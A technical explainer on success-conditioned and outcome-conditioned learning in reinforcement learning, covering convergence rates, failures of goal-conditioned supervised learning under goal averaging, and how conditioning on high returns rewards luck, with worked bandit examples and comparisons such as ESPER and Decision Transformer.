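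In their proof, they first show that the action values converge uniformly. Next, they show that if an action's limiting value is clearly below the best one, its probability relative to the best action's shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round, so the policy concentrates on the best actions. With continuous actions, the probability gathers in ever smaller neighbourhoods of those actions. They then show that the limiting values are the values of the limiting policy. Since that policy is greedy with respect to its own values, it satisfies Bellman's optimality equation and is therefore optimal.

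They also ran the update on a small grid of four rooms, where reaching the far corner gave a reward of 1 and every other move gave 0.001 to keep the rewards positive. The update converged smoothly over 100 runs from random starting policies. The experiment used near-exact action values and a separate entry for every state, as the theorem requires, so it provides little evidence about neural networks.

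### How many rounds a single choice takes

For a task with one choice and rewards of at most 1, Brun and Sun give an explicit bound. Let D be the first policy's probability of taking a best action, and let E be the best action's value divided by the second-best action's value. The gap to the best achievable reward is at most ε after k rounds if

k ≥ log((1 − D)/(Dε)) / log E.

In the three-action example, D is 0.2 and E is 1.6. For a gap of 0.01, the formula gives 12.7, so 13 rounds are enough, although only 9 are needed.

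The bound rises slowly as the best action's starting probability falls. If the third action had begun with a probability of one in a million, the bound would rise only to 40 rounds, because D appears inside a logarithm. The bound is much larger when the best two actions have similar success probabilities, because log E is then near zero. In the bandit whose arms succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, E is about 1.02, and the bound for a gap of 0.001 is 346 rounds.

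The bandit actually needs 110 rounds. The difference arises because the proof allows for a wrong choice to reduce the reward by as much as 1, when here it reduces it by 0.01. A second bound, log(1/D)/ε, does not depend on E. It gives 693 rounds for this bandit, so it doesn't help, but it keeps the guarantee finite when two actions are almost tied.

Štrupl and colleagues also prove a rate, which applies to longer tasks with finitely many states and actions. In each state, divide the optimal value of the best suboptimal action by the value of the best action, and let λ be the largest of these ratios. After n rounds, the gap is at most a constant times αⁿ, with

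α = 2λ / (0.9 + 1.1λ).

This is R-linear convergence, which means that the error stays below a sequence that shrinks by a fixed factor at each iteration. In the three-action example, λ is 0.625 and α is about 0.79, so the guaranteed convergence is slower than the actual convergence, in which each iteration multiplies the error by about 0.625. No general proof could establish a rate faster than shrinking by a fixed factor, because in one of the paper's examples, with two actions worth 2 and 1, the factor tends to one half.

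With continuous actions, the gap may not even shrink by a fixed factor each round. In another example from the paper, the action is a number between 0 and 1, the reward is the action plus 1, and the first policy picks uniformly. The gap is 0.17 after 10 rounds and 0.02 after 100, and for large n it is roughly 2/n after n rounds. Improvement slows because there is always another action almost as good as the best.

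### Why longer tasks can take more

When an agent makes several choices in sequence, an early action can look bad because the policy chooses badly afterwards. Suppose an agent can finish immediately, with a 50% chance of success, or continue to a second choice, where a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10%. The initial policy continues half the time, but then takes the good action only one time in ten. Continuing therefore succeeds only 18% of the time at first, even though it is the best choice for an agent that then takes the good action.

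| Rounds | Probability of continuing | Success rate after continuing | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.340 |
| 1 | 0.265 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.820 | 0.585 |
| 3 | 0.371 | 0.890 | 0.645 |
| 5 | 0.654 | 0.900 | 0.762 |
| 10 | 0.973 | 0.900 | 0.889 |

The overall success rate rises in every round, as it must, but the process at first nearly halves the probability of the better move. After two rounds the policy has mostly learned the second choice, and it then takes several more rounds to restore the probability of the better move. With a longer sequence of choices, the same setback could occur at every step.

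Brun and Sun's theorem for discounted tasks has to allow for such reversals. It guarantees a gap of at most ε after a number of rounds of order 1/εᵖ, where p depends on the task. Scale the rewards so that no value exceeds 1. Let γ be the discount factor, let m be the smallest positive probability in the first policy, and let Φ be the initial value of the best available action in whichever state that value is lowest. Unless γ is small, a sufficient number of rounds is

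[2 log(1/m)/(1 − γ)] × (1/ε)ᵖ, with p = 1 + log(4γ/(Φ²(1 − γ))) / log(2/(1 + γ)).

For γ = 0.9 and Φ = 0.5, the exponent p is about 98, so the theorem guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after more than 10⁹⁸ rounds. The general version has a tunable parameter, but the best setting still gives a p of about 66. A separate formula for heavily discounted tasks gives an exponent of about 1.5 when γ is 0.1 and Φ is 0.9.

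These are worst-case upper bounds, and Brun and Sun suggest that typical tasks may converge faster. They also note that the bound seems loose. As γ approaches zero, the task becomes a single choice, for which they separately prove a rate of log(1/ε), but the theorem's rate approaches 1/ε.

The theorem is also compatible with the much faster rate from Štrupl and colleagues, because the two results describe different phases. The geometric rate starts only when the action values are close enough to their final levels to rank the actions correctly, and the 2021 proof puts no limit on how long that takes. The constant in that rate may also be enormous. Brun and Sun say in their appendix that the main difference between the papers is that their own bound counts every round from the start. For a given task that meets both sets of assumptions, the number of extra rounds needed to shrink an already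 small gap to ε grows only like log(1/ε), but the only explicit limit on the time before that phase is the theorem's very weak bound.

### Comparison with policy iteration and natural policy gradient

Policy iteration solves the two-choice task in two rounds. In the first round, it selects the good action at the second choice but selects finishing immediately at the first, because continuing still has a value of 0.18. In the second round, the recomputed value of continuing is 0.9, so it switches to continuing. The earlier policy doesn't slow this switch, because a greedy step ignores the old probabilities.

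In general, policy iteration needs on the order of log(1/ε) rounds on discounted tasks, and sometimes only log(log(1/ε)). For planning in an estimated model of the environment, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a limit proportional to 1/(1 − γ), ignoring logarithmic factors. When γ = 0.9, 1/(1 − γ) is only 10.

The comparison is a little unfair, because policy iteration requires the value of every action in every state. It produces deterministic policies, so running one gives no data about the actions it has dropped. Exact success conditioning keeps taking every action that can still succeed, so the next round can use the policy's own trajectories. Brun and Sun regard its slowness as partly a virtue, both for this reason and because the policy changes gradually.

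Natural policy gradient is a closer relative. It rescales the ordinary policy gradient to take account of how much each change of parameters alters the action probabilities. For a policy with a separate softmax score for every state and action, *An Approximate Policy Iteration Viewpoint of Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) writes the update as

π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(ηQ(s,a)),

where η is the step size. This is the exponential weighting that corresponds to a KL penalty, with η in place of one over the temperature. Since Q equals exp(log Q), success conditioning has the same form with η = 1 and log Q in place of Q.

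Both methods therefore converge geometrically on a single choice. Early proofs for natural policy gradient showed the gap shrinking like 1/t after t steps, and *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) reports that later work improved this to an exponential rate. Natural policy gradient has much better guarantees in longer tasks, where *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a rate that does not get worse as the number of states grows.

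Natural policy gradient methods also have an adjustable step size, η. With η = 5 in the three-action example, the success rate reaches 0.680, 0.776 and 0.795 after one, two and three rounds, while success conditioning needs ten rounds to pass 0.795. A larger η brings the update closer to the greedy step, and if the step size grows quickly enough, the method converges geometrically on discounted tasks as well. Success conditioning has no step size to adjust, but subtracting a constant from the rewards or amplifying the conditioning has a similar effect.

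### What repetition cannot recover

An action that starts with zero probability keeps zero probability, because every round multiplies its old probability. If the first policy in the three-action example never took the third action, the success rate would converge to 0.5, the higher of the other two actions' success rates. The convergence theorem still holds, but "optimal" now means optimal among the actions the first policy sometimes took.

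States with an initial value of zero cause a related problem, because no successful trajectory passes through them and so there is nothing to imitate. Brun and Sun remove such states and treat entering one as the end of the task. This is harmless if the first policy gives every action some probability, because then no policy can earn reward from a state where the first policy never does. But suppose a locked door leads to the reward and the first policy never tries the key. Standing at the door then has a value of zero, and the first round eliminates any action that only leads there. Adding the key to the agent's options later would not help, because the agent no longer goes to the door.

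With exact updates, an action that can still succeed may become very rare but never disappears, so the collapse that Russo worried about cannot happen, though it can when samples are limited. Suppose the three-action policy makes 20 attempts per round and a table of probabilities is refitted to the successes alone. Each attempt has a 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 chance of being a success with the third action, so there is a 3% chance that the first round contains none. The refitted table would then give the best action zero probability, and the policy would never try it again. With 100 attempts the risk is negligible, but an action that always succeeds and has a starting probability of one in a thousand still has a 37% chance of never being tried in 1,000 attempts. The 40-round bound for a one-in-a-million action is therefore of little use unless the action is sampled.

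Slow progress increases the risk that chance will eliminate the better action. In the two-armed bandit, one exact round adds only 0.005 to the better arm's probability. With 100 attempts there are about 50 successes, and chance alone typically moves the better arm's share of them by 0.07 in either direction. Over many rounds, the share fluctuates until the policy always picks the same arm, which is sometimes the worse one. A softmax network never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but a probability too small for the action to be sampled has much the same effect.

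Natural policy gradient has a similar weakness. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) studies it on single-choice problems with noiseless rewards. With exact gradients, it converges geometrically. When it has to estimate rewards from the actions it samples, it has some chance of converging to any action, however poor, because sampling an action makes it more likely to be sampled again. The ordinary policy gradient is slower with exact gradients, but it still converges to the best action when it has to sample. The paper proves that, in this setting, no algorithm that is certain to find the best action can converge faster than 1/t without outside information about which action that is. The paper does not study success conditioning, but success conditioning has the same fast rate with exact updates and the same dependence on its own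 samples.

One remedy is to collect data with a policy that takes every action often enough, as *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) recommends for policy gradients. Russo suggests adding exploration to success conditioning too. Exploration prevents permanent losses, but it also changes the policy that the process converges to. If a tenth of the attempts in every round of the three-action example pick an action uniformly at random, the conditioned policy keeps imitating the random picks that happen to succeed, and its success rate levels off at about 0.776. To reach 0.8, the designer has to reduce the exploration over time or correct for it with importance weights.

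## What goes wrong when one policy is trained for many goals?

Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) relabels each attempt with the goal it reached, so a single policy learns about each goal from attempts at all of them. This makes fuller use of the data, but it loses the guarantee, which holds for a single objective, that training won't make the policy worse. Eysenbach and colleagues show that a round of training can make the policy worse at reaching a goal, and that further rounds can make it worse still. More data or a larger network would not prevent this, because it happens even when every update is exact.

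### Averaging, then improvement

Let β(a|s,g) be the old policy when its user asks for goal g, called the commanded goal. The agent attempts many goals, and the training data pool the results. Each record contains a state, an action and a goal that the agent later reached, but not the goal commanded at the time. An exact round of training then amounts to two steps.

The first step averages the policies for the different goals:

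β̄(a|s) = Σ_g w(g|s) β(a|s,g),

where w(g|s) is the share of visits to state s that occurred during attempts at g. The second step reweights this average by its action values for each goal:

π(a|s,g) = β̄(a|s) × Q̄(s,a,g) / V̄(s,g).

Here Q̄ and V̄ are the values for reaching g in the pooled data. A single supervised loss produces both steps.

The second step is the success-conditioning update, and Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the resulting policy for g reaches g at least as well as the averaged policy β̄ does. But they call this an "apples-to-oranges comparison", because β̄ ignores which goal the user wants. The relevant comparison is with the old policy for the same goal, β(a|s,g). The new policy may do worse than that one, because the averaging step can lose more performance than the second step can recover.

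*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that when an attempt at one goal ends somewhere else, GCSL treats it only as a success at reaching the other place. GCSL never uses the attempt as evidence that the actions were unsuitable for the commanded goal.

### Three actions and three goals

Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate the two steps with a bandit that has three actions and three goals, called A, B and C here. Only the first action can reach A. The first action reaches C with probability 0.3, and the third reaches it with probability 0.4. The other numbers in this table are illustrative.

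| Action | Reaches A | Reaches B | Reaches C | Reaches no goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The first action is best for goal A, the second for B and the third for C. Suppose the old policy is already good, taking the best action for the commanded goal 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. If it makes 1,000 attempts at each goal, it takes each action 1,000 times, so the averaged policy picks each action a third of the time.

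Of the 700 records that reached C, 400 contain the third action and 300 contain the first. The new policy for C therefore takes the third action only 57% of the time, down from 90%. Of those 300 first-action records, 270 came from attempts at A that happened to reach C instead. They are genuine examples of reaching C, but there are so many only because the first action is the right one for A.

| Goal | Old policy | Averaged policy | After one round | After many rounds | Best possible |
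|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.630 | 0.233 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| B | 0.555 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.375 | 0.233 | 0.357 | 0.340 | 0.400 |

After one round, the success rate for every goal is well above the averaged policy's, as the theorem requires, but the rates for B and C are below the old policy's. The rate for C also falls in every later round. Eysenbach and colleagues found the same pattern in their version. Repeated training produced the optimal policy for the first goal but left the policies for the other two worse than they began.

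The result of a round depends on the old policies only through their average. Three perfect policies, one for each goal, would take each action a third of the time overall, as would three policies that chose at random. One round would therefore turn either set into the same new policies, with success rates of 0.700, 0.500 and 0.357. These are much better than the random policies but worse than the perfect ones on two of the three goals.

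The authors' main counterexample has one state, two equally common goals, and actions that lie along a line. One round lowers the reward by about 13%. From this example they draw three formal conclusions about outcome-conditioned cloning with several goals:

- The new policy for a goal may not be the best available.
- It may be worse than the old policy for that goal.
- Repeated rounds may lower the success rate every time.

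These proofs show only that failure is possible, and the 13% is not an estimate of the typical loss. They still weaken Ghosh and colleagues' argument that repeated rounds are necessary for good performance. Ghosh and colleagues also proved a lower bound for GCSL, but it does not rule out such failures, because a lower bound can rise while the true success rate falls.

### The loaded die

Paster, McIlraith and Ba had already given a simpler counterexample in *Planning from Pixels using Inverse Dynamics Models* (2020). The agent can roll either a fair die or a loaded die that always lands on 1, and its goal is to get a particular number. It should roll the loaded die when the goal is 1 and the fair die otherwise.

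Suppose the policy starts out perfect and makes 1,000 attempts at each of the six numbers. The 1,000 rolls of the loaded die all produce a 1. The 5,000 rolls of the fair die were attempts at other numbers, but about 833 of them also land on 1. The new policy for a 1 therefore rolls the loaded die only 1,000/1,833 of the time, or 55%. The next round has fewer loaded rolls to learn from, and after k rounds the probability of choosing the loaded die is

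6 / (6 + 5k).

The chance of getting a 1 on request falls from 100% to 62% after one round and 26% after ten. In the limit, the agent always rolls the fair die, so the chance is one in six.

Paster and colleagues give a general condition for this kind of failure when there is a single choice. It occurs if the best action for one goal sometimes reaches a second goal by accident, but less reliably than the best action for the second goal. One round of training then makes even an optimal policy suboptimal, because attempts at the first goal add accidental successes to the data for the second, and the new policy imitates them.

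With one choice and no randomness in the environment, this can't happen, because an action either always reaches a goal or never does. In their later work on UDRL and GCSL, Štrupl and colleagues prove that repeated rounds also reach optimal policies in longer deterministic tasks, when the command includes the number of steps and the starting policy tries every action. But a labelling rule that looks ahead a random number of steps can produce inferior demonstrations even in a deterministic environment, because it gives a slow route to a goal a value that is lower than the best but still positive.

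### When averaging is harmless

The weights w(g|s) determine how much the policies mix. If attempts at different goals pass through different states, only one goal has any weight in each state, and averaging changes nothing. This would happen, for example, if a robot learned to open a door in one room and stack blocks in another. Averaging can help when different goals need similar actions in the same state, because each goal then has more data for estimating the right action.

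Training one policy for many goals causes problems when attempts at different goals pass through the same states but need different actions there. Eysenbach and colleagues expect this to be more common when the starting states or goals vary widely, or when the environment is random. A bandit is the worst case for averaging because it has only one state, which all the goals share.

How often the user commands each goal also matters. In the die example, if a share p of the attempts aim for a 1, and p is above one in six, the probability of choosing the loaded die for that goal settles at (6p − 1)/(5p).

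| Share of attempts that aim for a 1 | Eventual probability of the loaded die | Eventual chance of a 1 on request |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 1/2 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| 9/10 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows the simplest solution. If the user cares about only one goal, the agent should pursue only that goal whenever it collects data. The average then contains a single policy, so averaging has no effect and every round is an ordinary success-conditioning update. If the updates are exact and the other conditions for convergence hold, the process reaches the best policy for that goal. The equivalence between two-goal cloning and reward-weighted regression also relied on this restriction.

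With this solution, the agent loses its competence at everything else. Once it always rolls the loaded die, its attempts provide no new data about getting a 2 or a 5. When there are several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues advise choosing the mix of commands so that the averaged policy is a good starting point for all of them. They also recommend never commanding failure during data collection, because attempts to fail would make the averaged policy worse.

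### What the averaged policy leaves out

The two-step account treats the pooled data as if the averaged policy had produced it. Eysenbach and colleagues state that the two match both in how often each state and action occurs and in which outcomes follow. The frequencies do match, but the outcomes need not match in longer tasks.

Suppose some trips go from home to the station and end there, while others start at the station and go to the airport. The averaged policy doesn't carry its goal from one step to the next, so it would sometimes travel from home to the station and then on to the airport. The pooled data contain no such trip, because each real attempt had a single goal throughout. Russo's suggestion to include the history in the state lets the formula describe the mixture correctly, but it doesn't add a home-to-airport trip to the data.

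Combining pieces of separate trajectories into a new route is called stitching, and it requires the model to act on a pair of state and goal that never appeared together in training. In the example, no record made at home has the airport as its label, so the supervised loss does not specify what to do at home when the airport is the goal. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) argues that supervised methods should not be expected to stitch, even with very large datasets and models, and reports that they failed on datasets designed to test stitching. Methods based on dynamic programming can stitch because they pass value from the airport back to the station and from the station back to home. As a remedy for supervised methods, the paper suggests augmenting the data.

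### Dividing out the average

For users who want good policies for several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues propose normalised outcome-conditioned cloning. It divides the conditional model π(a|s,g) by a plain behaviour clone of the pooled data, π_N(a|s), which learns the average β̄. As before, this ratio equals Q̄/V̄, and the method applies it to the old policy for the same goal:

π_new(a|s,g) ∝ β(a|s,g) × π(a|s,g) / π_N(a|s).

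To choose an action, the agent samples several candidates from its old policy for g and picks one with probability proportional to the ratio. Paster and colleagues earlier used a similar division in GLAMOR, a method that plans whole sequences of actions.

In the three-goal bandit, the conditional model for C gives the three actions probabilities of 0.429, 0 and 0.571. Dividing these by one third and multiplying by the old probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 gives a new policy that takes the third action 96% of the time. The success rate rises from 0.375 to 0.396 for C and from 0.555 to 0.592 for B. With further rounds, the success rates for all three goals approach their best possible values.

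Removing the average from the action probabilities is not always enough in longer tasks, because Q̄ still describes what happens when the agent keeps acting as it did in the pooled data. Suppose an agent pursues goals X and Y equally often. From the start, it can take a path that reaches X half the time and otherwise reaches neither goal, or it can cross a bridge to a junction where turning left always reaches X and turning right always reaches Y. The old policy always makes the correct turn for its goal. When pursuing Y, it always crosses the bridge. When pursuing X, it takes the path or the bridge with equal probability, so it reaches X 75% of the time.

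In 1,000 attempts at each goal, the agent takes the path 500 times and reaches X on 250 of them. It crosses the bridge 1,500 times and reaches X on 500 of them. In the pooled data, the bridge has a value of 1/3 for reaching X, compared with 1/2 for the path, because most of the crossings were on the way to Y. Normalised cloning therefore shifts the policy for X towards the path, and its success rate falls to 70%, then towards 50% in later rounds. Ordinary outcome-conditioned cloning would have raised the success rate for X to 83%, because every record that reached X came from an attempt at X.

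Eysenbach and colleagues recognise that Q̄ is the wrong value and add a second change to correct for this. When an attempt at goal g reaches another goal g′, the method uses it as an example for g′ only if the policy for g′ would have taken the same actions with nearly the same probability. They check this with an importance ratio, the product of β(a|s,g′)/β(a|s,g) over the steps from the recorded action to the outcome. The ratio must lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A small ε keeps the values accurate but leaves each goal with less data from attempts at other goals.

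For finitely many states, actions and goals, and with exact training, they state that the gap to the optimal return is eventually at most

2γε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and returns lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, this is 180ε. The bound therefore says nothing unless ε is below about 0.0056, which means that the two policies must agree to within about half a percent over the whole stretch of trajectory. A limit that strict would rule out most of the sharing between goals that makes relabelling attractive.

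The rule also seems too weak for the proof, which assumes that the policies for different goals have action values within ε of each other. The rule only removes relabelled examples whose ratios are too far from 1. In the bridge example, it removes nothing that affects X, because all the records that reached X came from attempts at X. The published algorithm still trains the plain behaviour clone on all the data, including the attempts at Y, so the bridge still looks worse than the path. Applying the same restriction to both models, separately for each goal, would solve the problem in this example.

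### How much it matters in practice

Eysenbach and colleagues removed the restriction in their experiments by setting ε to infinity, so they tested the division by the average but not the full algorithm described in the proof. In a separate check on one navigation task, adding the restriction did not reduce performance, even though it discarded many training examples.

The effect of averaging also appears outside bandits, in a small grid with two goals. The agent pursued one goal nine times as often as the other, and the researchers computed each update exactly, so there was no sampling error. Both methods learned near-optimal routes to the common goal, but only normalised cloning learned them for the rare goal. The other method did not because the average consisted mostly of actions that lead to the common goal.

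The larger tests used the benchmark from the original GCSL paper, which includes pushing a puck, opening a door and landing a spacecraft. The researchers compared normalised cloning with GCSL in three settings, with five random seeds for each experiment.

| Setting | Median gain from normalisation |
|---|---|
| Original tasks | 3% |
| Skewed actions | 149% |
| Skewed goals | 62% |

On the original tasks the gain is negligible and may depend on how the agents chose their actions, because each method used the way that suited it. GCSL sampled from its policy, while the normalised version took the most probable action. In the two skewed settings both methods sampled.

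To skew the actions, the researchers made a trained GCSL policy avoid its preferred action 95% of the time. Both methods then learned from the fixed dataset this produced. The 149% gain shows that dividing by the average helps to recover good actions that are rare in the data, but this experiment does not test what happens when the policy collects new data in every round. In the skewed-goal setting, the policies did collect new data, but the researchers drew the goals from a narrower range, such as door angles in only one half of the usual range, and used the same range for evaluation.

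Results from Paster and colleagues show the same pattern, but less consistently. After 500,000 steps of experience, GLAMOR reached 97% of its goals in a cart-and-pole task, compared with 9% for GCSL. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, GCSL did better, reaching 30% of its goals compared with 13% for GLAMOR. GLAMOR also searches for a good plan before acting, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of normalisation.

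The small gain on the original benchmark fits the earlier reports that GCSL works well. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that the benchmark happens to be easy because its actions and goals are spread almost evenly. Real data may well be less balanced. For example, data from a delivery robot that makes most of its trips to the same few addresses would be closer to the grid with one common goal and one rare one.

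## What does conditioning on a high return optimise?

In the loaded-die example, lucky attempts filled the training data for one goal. Conditioning on a high return has the same weakness even with only one objective. The highest returns come from both good actions and good luck, and a policy can copy only the actions.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a gambling task. The agent has three actions, and the behaviour policy picks each a third of the time. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, and one of these pays 1 half the time but has a mean of −2.5. Among the records with a return of exactly 1, two-thirds contain the sure action and one-third contain this gamble. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

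2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

More data would not help. Losing gambles are labelled with a different return, so they don't affect what an exact model does when the user asks for a return of 1.

Conditioning on a return therefore changes how the environment appears to behave, as well as changing the policy. This gamble always succeeds in the trajectories that earned 1, but it can fail when the policy acts in the real environment.

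### When the policy delivers the return requested

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove how far the policy can fall short of the request. Take a task with H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let f(s) be the target return in state s, and let J be the expected return of the policy conditioned on f. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Return coverage.** From every initial state s₁, the behaviour policy earns exactly the target f(s₁) with probability at least α.
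- **Near determinism.** For every state and action, there is one usual reward and one usual next state, and the probability of anything else is at most ε.
- **Consistent targets.** The target falls by the reward received at each step, so f(s) = r + f(s′).

The shortfall then satisfies

E[f(s₁)] − J ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

This bound assumes unlimited data and an exact model. A corollary shows that, for some choice of target, the policy's expected return is within ε(1/α + 3)H² of the optimal expected return. If the environment is deterministic (ε = 0), α is positive, and the target equals the optimal value of each initial state, the conditioned policy is optimal, even if the initial state is random.

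In a deterministic environment, after action a₁, the agent earns f(s₁) in total exactly when it earns the new target, f(s₂) = f(s₁) − r₁, from the next state onwards. So P(f(s₁)|s₁,a₁) = P(f(s₂)|s₂), and the numerator in the formula for the first step cancels the denominator for the second. Multiplying the formulas for all H steps leaves the behaviour policy's distribution over action sequences, restricted to those that earned the target, and replaying any of these sequences earns it again.

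The ratio ε/α in the bound measures what share of the trajectories that reached the target return could have done so by luck. If flukes happen 1% of the time and the target return occurs 2% of the time, that share could be as high as half. With H = 10, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the policy falls short by at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If the user asks for a rarer return, with α = 0.001, the bound rises to about 100, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 10.

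Coverage can fail in a deterministic environment too. If reaching the optimal return requires stitching separate trajectories together, the data contain no trajectory that achieves it from the start, so α is zero. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether neural networks can overcome this by generalising to unseen returns. In a simple navigation task, a small network succeeded when the usual behaviour at the start led towards the goal. It failed when the researchers added trajectories that went the other way, which suggests that it had only been copying the usual behaviour.

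### Two counterexamples

The same paper gives two single-choice examples in which a little randomness does a lot of damage. We can set ε to 0.01 in both.

In the first example, one action always gives a return of 0.99, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. The behaviour policy chooses each action half the time, so its average return is 0.5. Only the risky action ever gives a return of 1, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses it, and the average return falls to 0.01. Conditioning on 0.99 would solve the problem, because the policy would then always choose the safe action. But to choose that target, the user has to know the best policy's average return.

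No choice of target solves the second example. Both actions pay either 1 or 0. The better one succeeds 99% of the time, but the behaviour policy takes it only 1% of the time. The worse one succeeds 1% of the time, and the behaviour policy takes it on the other 99% of occasions. Both actions therefore produce the same number of successes:

0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.

Conditioned on success, the policy chooses each of the two actions half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, although it could succeed 99% of the time. Conditioning on a return of 0 would be far worse.

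Brandfonbrener and colleagues present this as a failure because they compare the policy with the best one, and it falls 0.49 short. Russo's guarantee compares it with the behaviour policy, which succeeded only about 2% of the time, so by that standard a single round has improved the success rate by a factor of 25. The two papers agree on what the policy does and differ only in what they compare it with. If the agent can collect new data, a second round raises the success rate to 98%.

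The first example is a real deterioration, from 0.5 to 0.01, but it does not contradict the guarantee either. The guarantee covers only the event that the user conditions on. Here that event is a return of exactly 1, and its probability doubles from 0.005 to 0.01.

### Thresholds as proxy objectives

Most users would accept any return above some threshold. Russo treats such a threshold as a proxy, a success criterion that stands in for the true objective. He compares it with what he calls the faithful random labelling, which preserves expected return.

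Write A for an action's advantage under the true objective and V for the state's value, and put a tilde on the same quantities for the proxy. The policy conditioned on the proxy is β(1 + Ã/Ṽ). Its expected true advantage in a state is therefore Cov(A, Ã)/Ṽ, where the covariance is over the behaviour policy's actions. Faithful conditioning gives Var(A)/V. Dividing one by the other gives Russo's result:

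gain from proxy / gain from faithful labels = √(Ĩ/I) × Corr(A, Ã).

The first factor compares the action-influence of the two criteria. It exceeds 1 if success under the proxy depends more strongly on the choice of action. The second factor is the alignment, the correlation between an action's true advantage and its advantage under the proxy. A proxy beats faithful labels when the extra influence outweighs the loss of alignment, and it makes the policy worse when the alignment is negative. (In tasks with several steps, this compares the gains from a single choice.)

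In the first counterexample, faithful conditioning would raise the average return from 0.5 to 0.980, a gain of 0.480. Conditioning on a return of 1 has 1.02 times as much influence, but its alignment is −1 because the only action that ever yields a return of 1 is the one with the lower average. The formula therefore gives a gain of −1.02 × 0.480 = −0.49, which lowers the average return to 0.01.

Russo's own example has 100 arms, which the behaviour policy pulls equally often. One special arm gives a reward of about 0.9 with little variation. The other 99 have a mean reward of 0.5, but their rewards are often close to 0 or 1. He draws these rewards from symmetric beta distributions whose shape parameter varies between 0.3 and 0.7. The table uses a shape parameter of 0.5 for all 99 arms to make the numbers easy to calculate.

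| Criterion for success | Special arm succeeds | Other arms succeed | New probability of special arm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (behaviour policy) | | | 0.010 | 0.504 |
| Faithful labels | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.508 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 0.917 | 0.295 | 0.030 | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.9 | 0.580 | 0.205 | 0.028 | 0.511 |
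| Reward above 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.064 | 0.002 | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 gives about 2.6 times the gain of faithful labels, because the special arm nearly always passes it and the others usually don't. At 0.99, the special arm almost never passes but the volatile arms sometimes do, so the policy moves away from the best arm and ends up worse than before. The absolute changes are small because each arm starts with a probability of 1% and the average reward cannot fall below 0.5. In the first counterexample, the same mistake loses almost all of the reward.

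When the moderate arms' reward distributions differ in shape, as in Russo's version, conditioning on a very high threshold also favours the most volatile of these arms. This doesn't change the average reward, since they all have the same mean, but a risk-averse user would be worse off because they would take on more risk for no gain in average reward.

The right threshold depends on the task, so one option is to find it by experiment. Wachi and colleagues train a return-conditioned policy offline and then adjust its targets while it runs. They found that their policies' returns often differed from the targets, sometimes in the unsafe direction. They prove that, in a nearly deterministic environment, the difference is a smooth random function of the target plus a small bias. Measuring the difference at a few targets therefore helps predict it at nearby ones. Their algorithm uses these measurements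 to search for a high reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit with high probability. This search would solve the first counterexample, where a better target exists, but not the second.

### Conditioning on what the agent controls

The alternative is to change the label so that it no longer contains luck. Paster and colleagues prove exactly when a label qualifies. Suppose that training is exact and that the label z sometimes occurs in the data. Then the policy conditioned on z reliably achieves it if and only if

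P(next state | history, action, z) = P(next state | history, action).

In other words, the label must add no information about the next state beyond what the history and action already provide. A label that records only which action the agent took meets this condition, but a return of 1 in the gambling task does not, because it also reveals that the gamble succeeded.

ESPER learns suitable labels and trains a policy on them in three phases. In the first, one network sorts trajectories into clusters while a second predicts each next state from the history, the action and the cluster. Training pushes the first network towards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions and away from clusters that help the second network. In the next phase, ESPER computes the average return in each cluster. Finally, it trains an ordinary policy conditioned on this average instead of the actual return.

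If the clusters in the second counterexample correspond to the two actions, their average returns are 0.99 and 0.01. Every record of the better action now has the label 0.99, including the few that failed. A policy conditioned on 0.99 always takes the better action, even though the behaviour policy hardly ever did.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and Conservative Q-Learning on three tasks involving chance: the gambling task, Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes left an opening, and a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048. The best possible average in each task is 1. The table shows each method's best result, averaged over three training runs.

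| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for Decision Transformer is doubtful because, according to the paper's text, the return-conditioned agent never averaged more than 0.2. ESPER scores higher than either figure. In the game 2048, using all five million frames of data instead of 5% of them did not improve the return-conditioned agent, whereas ESPER came closer to its targets. This is the expected result if the problem is the label rather than a shortage of data.

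ESPER depends on a reasonably accurate model of the environment and on adversarial training, which can be sensitive to its settings. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) also argues that ESPER removes luck in the transitions but not in the rewards, and that it gives the same label to quite different behaviours with the same average return, so the policy blends them.

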